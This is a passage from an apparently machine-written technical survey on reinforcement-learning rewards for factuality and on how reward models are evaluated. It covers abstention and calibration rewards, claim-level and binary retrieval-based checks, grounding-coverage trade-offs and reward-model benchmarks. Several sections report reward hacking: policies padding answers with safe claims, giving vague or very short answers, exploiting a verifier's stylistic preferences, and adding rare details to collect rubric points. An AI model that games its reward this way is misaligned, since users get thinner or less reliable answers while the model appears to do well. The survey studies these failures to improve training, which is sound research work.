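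attempt: p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

abstain: a

Abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing when p is below (1 + a)/2. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a to 0, so the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, with 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. The expected reward for a guess is then p, so the model should answer unless its chance of being right is below 10%.

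GRPO applies the TruthRL threshold without needing an estimate of p. An abstention has a positive advantage when the group's mean score is below 0, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the mean is −0.375, so training makes abstaining more likely. If five answers are right and two are wrong, the mean is +0.375 and training makes abstaining less likely.

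### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with a language model as the verifier. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it also received retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on known answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| SFT including abstentions | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
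| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

(The third row comes from a model that learned to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts.)

The three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points compared with the right-or-wrong reward. On a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3% and right answers from 40.1% to 38.7%.

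The model also seems to have learned more than a habit of abstaining. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, which it was not trained on, it abstained only 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. The model trained to abstain through SFT abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

#### Choosing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also tried other values of a. By the formula above, a = −0.5 lowers the threshold to 25% and a = 0.5 raises it to 75%. The models moved in the expected direction:

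| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measure truthfulness as right answers minus wrong ones, which scores responses the same way that reward does. If the measure counted an abstention as half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 for abstaining would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. Developers should set the reward according to how much harm an error does, which will differ between a trivia game and a question about drug doses.

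Giving extra credit for abstaining on questions that the starting model never got right lowered the score, right answers minus wrong answers, from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suggest that this happened because the list of those questions goes out of date as the model learns.

The verifier matters at least as much as the value of a. When the team replaced the language model verifier with a rule-based check, the trained model gave wrong answers only 3.6% of the time, but by the team's figures it almost never gave a right one, probably because a strict rule rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. If the check accepts only half of all correct answers, even a model that is certain of the answer can expect no more reward for giving it than for abstaining.

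#### Adding a reward for reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Wei and colleagues tested whether scoring the reasoning as well would help. They combined a reasoning score with the three-valued reward in three ways:

| Reward | Right minus wrong | Wrong | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.2 | 19.4% | 56.6 |
| Outcome × (1 + reasoning) | 37.0 | 19.4% | 54.7 |
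| Outcome + λ × reasoning | 36.1 | 19.1% | 59.1 |
| Outcome × reasoning, for right answers only | 35.6 | 19.3% | 55.1 |

None of the combinations improved truthfulness, and only the additive version improved the reasoning score, which was 50.2 before training. The formulas partly explain this. In the first combination, good reasoning doubles the penalty for a wrong answer, from −1 to −2. In the last, a right answer with worthless reasoning earns 0, the same as an abstention. The outcome reward had already raised the reasoning score by 6 points without measuring reasoning.

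#### Abstaining without being asked

These models abstain when prompted to, but may not do so in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

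They also found that models learn to be cautious faster than they learn facts. In one run, the rate of wrong answers on the TriviaQA question set dropped sharply within the first 40 training steps, and accuracy began to rise only after that.

### Rewarding an honest confidence

An abstention hides whether the model had a 5% or a 45% chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

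r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. It is small when a right answer comes with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence.

Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
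| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model earns the most when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p² on average, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. Because p² is never negative, the model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Under a logarithmic penalty, the other common choice for forecasts, it could gain this way, because an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would earn about −0.23 on average, while the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0.

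Damani and colleagues report that RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary RL and gave much better calibrated confidences, including on tasks outside the training data, whereas ordinary RL made calibration worse. But a calibrated model still answers every question, and Wei and colleagues point out that it therefore still makes false statements when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A developer can withhold answers below some confidence and change that cut-off after training, while changing TruthRL's threshold requires retraining.

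### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography written by a language model may contain thirty statements, and the model's confidence may vary from one to the next. Most methods score such a text by splitting it into claims and checking each against outside evidence. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) does this in three steps.

1. A language model extracts the claims that someone could verify, leaving out opinions and advice.
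2. A search engine retrieves evidence for each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

If the answer contains N claims, the evidence supports S of them, and a good answer of this type should contain about K correct claims, the score is:

P = S / N, R = min(S / K, 1), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of claims that are supported, and R rises with the number of supported claims until it reaches K. With K = 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75. An answer with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but scores 0.40 because it has too few claims.

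Precision alone makes a poor training reward. If eight of an answer's ten claims are right, its precision is 0.8. Adding a useful claim with a 70% chance of being right lowers the expected precision to 0.79, while adding an obvious claim with a 99% chance raises it to 0.82. Training on precision therefore rewards the policy for dropping informative but uncertain claims and padding the answer with safe ones.

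*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds two terms to counter this:

r = precision + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

The logarithm rewards each additional supported claim, but by a smaller amount each time. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not; this term is meant to discourage true but irrelevant material. After training with this reward, hallucination rates (the share of claims that the evidence did not support) fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and answers became 23% more detailed.

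All of these checks end in one score for the whole answer, unlike the sentence-level factuality reward of Wu and colleagues.

### Binary RAR

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the claim-by-claim score with one score for the whole answer. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 0 if the retrieved documents contradict anything in the answer and 1 otherwise, so the model loses no reward for leaving information out or for making claims that the documents neither support nor contradict.

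The team took factual questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and saved up to ten web pages for each before training. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B scored the whole answer against them. Skipping claim extraction made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore. The team used GRPO with a KL penalty to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which had already been through full post-training.

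The table gives the main results for Qwen3-8B. The long-form figure averages the results of two tests, one on biographies and one on other topics, many of them obscure. The short-form figure is the share of wrong answers on PopQA, which asks about entities of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | Long-form hallucination rate | Short-form wrong answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
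|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on the more factual answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| RL, judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| RL, continuous VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The two factuality rewards reduced long-form errors by similar amounts, but the continuous one also lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore-trained model had learned to write general, superficial descriptions, one of the shortcuts that rewarding precision encourages. Using the judge's rating of overall quality as the reward made long answers less factual. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

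Binary RAR made biographies shorter mostly by removing errors. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The hallucination rate on biographies was still 45.8% after training.

#### Why the model doesn't always abstain

On short questions, "I don't know" earns the full reward of 1 because no document contradicts it. An attempted answer has an expected reward of only p, the probability that it is correct. The policy would therefore maximize this reward by abstaining whenever it is less than certain, but the KL penalty keeps it answering.

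The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Right answers and abstentions both earn 1, so the ratio between them stays the same while wrong answers nearly disappear. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer 30% of the time, abstains 5% and is wrong 65%. The best policy then gives about 86% right answers and 14% abstentions. If the starting model is never right, only abstentions can earn a reward.

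A real policy can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones this cleanly on new questions, but abstentions still mostly replaced wrong answers. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and right answers from about 20% to 18%, while abstentions rose to 55%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not forgotten the facts.

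#### What the reward depends on

With a KL coefficient of 0.001, one version of the training taught the model to avoid contradictions by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues don't name the model in that test. The safe value probably depends on the model, since their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score, while their Qwen3-4B run used 0.003.

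Three other versions of the reward show that a two-valued scale isn't enough by itself:

- Giving 1 when VeriScore was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise still made the model less useful.
- Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led to true but less relevant statements.
- Having the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit its taste for certain styles.

Chen and colleagues attribute their results to the combination of a verdict on the whole answer and a reward with two values.

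### Grounding that costs content

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The team, many of whom also worked on the 2025 study of refusals, trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with several rewards. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, and the other half were open questions from WildChat.

An answer counts as grounded if every factual sentence is supported by the supplied document or, if there is no document, by reliable general knowledge. The reward G is 1 for a grounded answer and 0 otherwise. Two language models drafted a rubric for each question, and a third merged the drafts into a list of up to 25 required and optional points. Coverage, C, is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. Optional points contribute the remaining 0.2, but only if the answer includes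 every required point.

| Reward, Qwen3-4B | Grounding | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| G only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| G plus rewards for detail and preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Soft mixture | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| C only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

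CL-bench scores answers against checklists for tasks outside the training data. The last column is a win rate on creative-writing prompts. The grounding-only reward nearly doubled grounding but cut coverage by more than a quarter and halved the creative-writing score. Rewarding coverage alone did the reverse. On the DeepSeek model, the rewards built on G without a rubric raised grounding from 0.206 to about 0.5 and cut coverage from 0.364 to between 0.16 and 0.22. In early runs, the model's answers became shorter within a few training steps, so the team added a penalty for very short answers.

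The soft mixture was the only reward that improved on the starting model in grounding, coverage and both outside tests, for both models:

r = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W

Here W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. A grounded answer earns at least 0.5 and an ungrounded one at most 0.5, so the mixture never ranks an ungrounded answer above a grounded one. The mixture mainly affects how ungrounded answers are rewarded, since they all score 0 under G alone. Only about a fifth of the starting model's answers were grounded. Even if all prompts were equally hard, about 15% of GRPO groups of eight would contain no grounded answer, and G alone would provide no learning signal from them. The mixture still rewards the more complete answers in such a group.

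It also changes whether a risky sentence is worth writing, because under G alone adding a factual sentence never raises the expected reward. Suppose a rubric has five required points and a new sentence would cover one of them with an 80% chance of being supported. Covering the point adds 0.4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.064 to the expected reward. If the answer so far has a 30% chance of being grounded, the added risk subtracts 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, so including the sentence gives a higher expected reward. If that chance is 90%, the risk subtracts 0.09, and leaving the sentence out gives a higher expected reward.

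#### Other ways to pay for content

Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long answers, with a reward of 1 only if the reference material supported every claim. The models learned to avoid errors by saying less, even though the reward deducted up to 0.2 for thin answers. Two alternatives worked no better. One added a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's, but the judge usually preferred the shorter, more accurate answer, so the number of claims didn't rise. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, which made answers longer but led to the lowest accuracy of the three rewards. Unlike a rubric, neither alternative specifies which claims the answer needs.

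*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, explains that the previous version learned mainly from rubrics. Once that version met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which raised the risk of false statements. Training for the new version therefore also includes fact-checking. A small model extracts the claims from each answer, and a search agent labels each one supported, refuted or uncertain. Reusing earlier verdicts for repeated claims cuts outside searches by about 85%, but the system can mistake claims that differ only in a dose for the same claim.

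Baichuan scales the penalty for false claims with the model's performance on the medical task, so the penalty is weak at first and grows as the model improves. A full penalty from the start would push a model that can't yet score well on the rubric toward nearly empty answers. With the scaled penalty, the model first has to learn to give useful answers.

### Why the two results differ

Binary RAR and the grounding-only reward both give 1 or 0 to a whole answer, yet only the second seems to have made answers much less informative. The experiments differ in several ways:

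| | Binary RAR | Grounding only |
|---|---|---|
| An answer fails if | the documents contradict something in it | any factual sentence lacks support |
| Training prompts | Open factual questions | Half open questions, half about a supplied document |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 or 0.003 | Not stated |
| Protection against thin answers | Training stops if any general benchmark drops by more than 10% | A penalty for very short answers |
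| Measure of content | Correct claims per biography, AlpacaEval | Share of rubric points covered |

The rule for failing an answer probably matters most. Suppose an answer has 14 factual sentences and fails if any one of them fails. Under a lenient rule that fails only contradicted sentences, if each sentence has a 98% chance of passing, the whole answer passes 75% of the time, and cutting it to seven sentences raises this to 87%. Under a strict rule that requires each sentence to be supported, if each has an 85% chance of passing, the answer passes only 10% of the time, and halving it raises this to 32%. Halving the answer triples the expected reward under the strict rule but adds only about a sixth under the lenient one. The lenient rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues' continuous reward for uncontradicted claims also reduced the quality of answers.

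A weak KL penalty has a similar effect, as the very short answers in Chen and colleagues' test show. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty in their 2025 study. They don't give its value for the 2026 experiments, so the penalty's role in the loss of coverage is unknown.

#### Where the coverage went

The fall in coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 is also less general than it appears. It is an average over four tests, and the results for each test are very different:

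| Coverage, Qwen3-4B | Before | G only | Soft mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Open factual questions | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Biographies, with an article supplied | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Biographies from memory | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The test of writing biographies from memory accounts for about 70% of the total fall in coverage. But coverage on that test dropped below 0.05 with every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the drop isn't specific to the grounding reward. Without that test, average coverage falls only from 0.48 to 0.43, and all of that loss comes from questions about a supplied document. The grounding-only reward did not reduce coverage on open questions, which are closest to what Binary RAR trained on.

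The 2025 study allows a comparison in the same units as Binary RAR's biographies. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims per answer. Wang and colleagues trained each model twice, once scoring only the final answer and once scoring a summary of the model's reasoning:

| Correct claims per answer | Before | Final answer scored | Summary scored |
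|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document, Qwen3-4B | 7.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Supplied document, MiMo-7B | 12.1 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Biographies, MiMo-7B | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The models lost 40% to 60% of their correct claims when answering from supplied documents. On biographies, the results ranged from a 43% loss to a gain. This difference makes sense because about 84% of the claims that the starting models drew from documents were already correct, so shortening an answer mostly removed true claims. Only 19% to 29% of their claims in biographies were correct, which left many false ones to remove. Chen and colleagues counted correct claims only on biographies, where a model has the best chance of shortening its answers without losing many correct claims.

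The measures also favour different answers. A count of correct claims doesn't measure whether they are the ones the user needed, and a rubric that combines two models' lists may penalise an answer for omitting things that few users would miss. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a general benchmark fell too far. This was sensible, but it means they partly selected their model for the quality that AlpacaEval measures, so the reward is not the only reason the score stayed up.

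### Binary or continuous?

If strictness, the KL penalty and the prompts explain so much of Binary RAR's results, the choice between a binary and a continuous reward may matter less than those results suggest. Direct comparisons by other teams found little difference. In the 2025 study, Wang and colleagues replaced their all-or-nothing reward with the share of supported claims. The continuous version was slightly better when they counted individual claims, but had little advantage when they checked whether an answer was entirely correct.

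Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models with both Binary RAR and the continuous VeriScore reward as baselines for a method of their own. The table shows the average F1 on five tests of long answers, using the VeriScore formula above:

| Starting model | Before | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
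| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards are never more than 0.7 points apart, and neither helped the two smaller Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with the original results. If Binary RAR removes three-quarters of the false claims in a biography and keeps the true ones, F1 should rise clearly, because precision rises and recall stays the same. But on biographies by Qwen3-8B, Luo and colleagues measured an F1 of 39.9 before training and 40.1 after. This suggests that Chen and colleagues' gains depend on the details of the training, though it doesn't refute them, since teams often tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. F1 also doesn't measure the vague or off-topic writing that lowered the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score.

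Yin and colleagues found that a graded reward for financial answers beat a binary one, contrary to the Binary RAR result. A continuous score seems to work when, as in their experiment, the checks are precise and a separate reward covers content. When the verifier is noisy or favours a certain style, a binary reward gives the policy fewer small score differences to exploit, but the policy learns nothing from groups in which every answer fails.

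Luo and colleagues' own method uses the claim scores without RL. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, depending on how many of the step's claims the evidence supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to keep what came from reliable steps, and SFT trains the model to produce the labels and the cautious answer. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1, compared with 65.8 for Binary RAR, and its score on biographies rose by almost 10 points.

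## How reward models are evaluated

Developers discovered many of the faults described so far, such as a process reward model giving full marks to an answer with no solution in it, only after training a policy on the reward. Training runs are expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to find these faults. They can test whether a reward model agrees with human labels, whether it picks good answers from a set, and whether training on it produces a better policy. A reward model can do well on any one of these tests and badly on another.

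### Agreement with labels

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labeled as better. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the difference between the two scores doesn't matter, so 0.51 and 0.50 count the same as 5 and −5. *RewardBench* (2024) established pairwise accuracy as the usual test, using pairs from chat, reasoning and safety. When the labels are human preferences, disagreement between labelers limits accuracy, as it did for InstructGPT.

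*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this limit by using answers that are objectively right or wrong. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and succeeds only if the right one scores highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would succeed on only 73% of prompts (0.9³) if its mistakes were independent.

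The best model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%:

| Domain | Example item | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | How do Test and one-day cricket differ? A wrong answer invents a "bat-smacking bonus". | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | Explain the root of "politics" with an emoji after every sentence. Wrong answers leave some out. | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | What kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°? Wrong answers call it obtuse. | 77.6% |
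| Safety | How do I build a tattoo gun at home? The right answer declines. | 96.7% |
| Focus | What were the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945? A wrong answer describes environmental effects. | 98.4% |
| Ties | Name a colour of the rainbow. | 81.2% |

Each question in the last domain has many right answers. A reward model should score all of them above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose "red" and "green" are right and "brown" is wrong. A model that scores them 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5 passes. If the model scores "red" 4.0 instead, it still ranks the right answers above the wrong one, but training would push the policy towards "red" harder than away from "brown".

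Two of the other domains, factuality and safety, are easier than their names suggest. In more than half of the factuality items, some of the wrong answers come from models that Malik and colleagues instructed to make subtle errors, and these were easier for reward models to detect than natural mistakes. Each safety item has one answer that refuses and three that comply, so a reward model that favoured any refusal would presumably score well. A safety score of 96.7% is therefore little evidence of whether training on this reward model would cause needless refusals.

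RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the length and style of the answers. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, RM-Bench tests whether a reward model is sensitive to subtle changes in content and resistant to style bias. For example, an item might pair a plain sentence that gives the right date for a treaty with a long answer that has headings and bullet points but gets the date wrong by a year. Malik and colleagues ran RM-Bench on 17 reward models, three of which they had deliberately trained on flipped labels. The other 14 scored between 65.9% and 71.2%.

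### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. The policy doesn't change. To evaluate the reward model, a developer checks how good the chosen answers are.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. They generated the answers with a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because a weak policy makes differences between reward models easier to see. If a policy answers correctly 30% of the time, a set of 16 independent answers contains at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time, so a perfect reward model would score 99.7% and a random one 30%. With a policy that is right 95% of the time, the range is only 95% to 100%. The reward models'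 average results correlated strongly (0.87) with their RewardBench 2 scores.

Best-of-N depends on which answer the reward model scores highest, while pairwise accuracy weights all pairs equally. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. Only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one such answer, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 2 points. But the chance that a set contains at least one such answer is 15% for 16 answers and 98% for 400. Rare mistakes therefore matter more as a developer searches harder for high scores, and RL involves a much harder search than best-of-16.

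The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) finds a similar divide for PRMs, which often beat outcome models at choosing among finished solutions but have a less clear advantage in RL.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal. RL also depends on the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that RL training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

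A small example shows why. Suppose a policy writes an excellent, a fair and a poor answer equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers:

| Answer | Model P | Model Q | Advantage under P | Advantage under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.92 | 1.0 | +0.01 | +0.43 |
| Fair | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Poor | 0.90 | 0.4 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | almost never sampled | almost never sampled |

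Model P ranks all six pairs correctly, while Model Q gets one wrong by scoring the fair answer below the poor one. If the advantage is the score minus the policy's average score, training with Q initially reinforces the excellent answer 43 times as strongly as training with P. Rescaling both models' scores to the same range wouldn't help, because most of P's range separates gibberish from everything else.

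Razin and colleagues measure reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

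GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which should undo much of the difference in the example but would also amplify any noise in P's scores. The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO.

#### The experiment

The team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, the gated reward model described earlier, stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback's answers. They also built one that kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed its scores together. The table shows three of the five and both versions of ArmoRM:

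| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

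The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This lead didn't last, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levels off sooner and can eventually fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward on UltraFeedback answers had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, including one built to be accurate but uninformative, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Razin and colleagues say the relationship can change with the set of models.

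The last column matters more in practice because a public benchmark measures accuracy on other models' answers. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the best of the five on the benchmark but the least accurate on the answers it would score in training. Reward models with this profile gave poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking.

High variance isn't enough either. In a comparison of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

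### Do benchmark scores predict results after PPO?

Malik and colleagues used the 17 reward models mentioned above to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Grouping the results by how well each reward model matched the policy gives:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's model family, with similar training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
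| Three of the same kind, with flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's model family, with different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identifies bad reward models. But among the nine competent, well-matched ones, scores span almost 19 points on the benchmark and only 1.2 points after PPO, and a higher benchmark score does not predict a better PPO result. The three models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Without the models with flipped labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7, mostly because the mismatched models scored so well on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RM-Bench and other benchmarks.

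The Llama-based models were also the best at choosing among the policy's own answers, so poor ranking of its starting answers can't explain their failure. Perhaps they ranked those answers well but with score gaps too small for the policy to learn from, as in Razin and colleagues' theory, or perhaps their rankings became less accurate as training changed the policy's answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

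*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Newer benchmarks predict these results somewhat better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. A correlation of 0.37 is still a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

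#### Right for the wrong reason

One explanation for the weak link is that a reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before each verdict. On a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, RRM-32B scored 88.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%. These scores aren't comparable with the one-in-four scores above. *R-Align* also used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

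The explanations differed much more than the verdicts. Among correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's explanations and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's did not give the real reason. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason, so a policy trained on that judgement could learn to write lists.

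Two reward models are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, which may have helped it for the reasons Malik and colleagues found. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so its own low rate of bad reasons (1.7%) is unsurprising.

Accuracy does not measure whether a reward model's correct verdicts come with good explanations. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with a bad explanation rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the explanation were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. Lai and colleagues report that policies trained with such models also improved.

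#### Errors with different effects

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examines how each ranking error affects training. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help if the policy writes that answer more often than an excellent one. Without this error, training can raise the mediocre answer's probability first and then stall there for a long time. Model Q in the earlier example makes this kind of error when it scores the fair answer below the poor one.

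The paper turns this into versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it would do for a given policy. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted results after RL better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Because they depend on the policy, a public leaderboard can't provide them for every user.

### Tests for fine-grained rewards

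All of these benchmarks score whole answers, so a reward model that scores separate qualities or steps can do well on them and still score some of those qualities or steps incorrectly.

#### Accuracy for each quality

Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their relevance, factuality and completeness models separately, on labels for each. MRMBench offers a public test of this kind for six qualities. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, freeze a reward model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal representation from which it computes its score. An item is one prompt and one answer, which the probe must label as, for example, correct or incorrect. The hard version adds a middle label, such as "partially correct". The table compares a chat model with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model built from it that has the highest average on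 both versions among the models listed:

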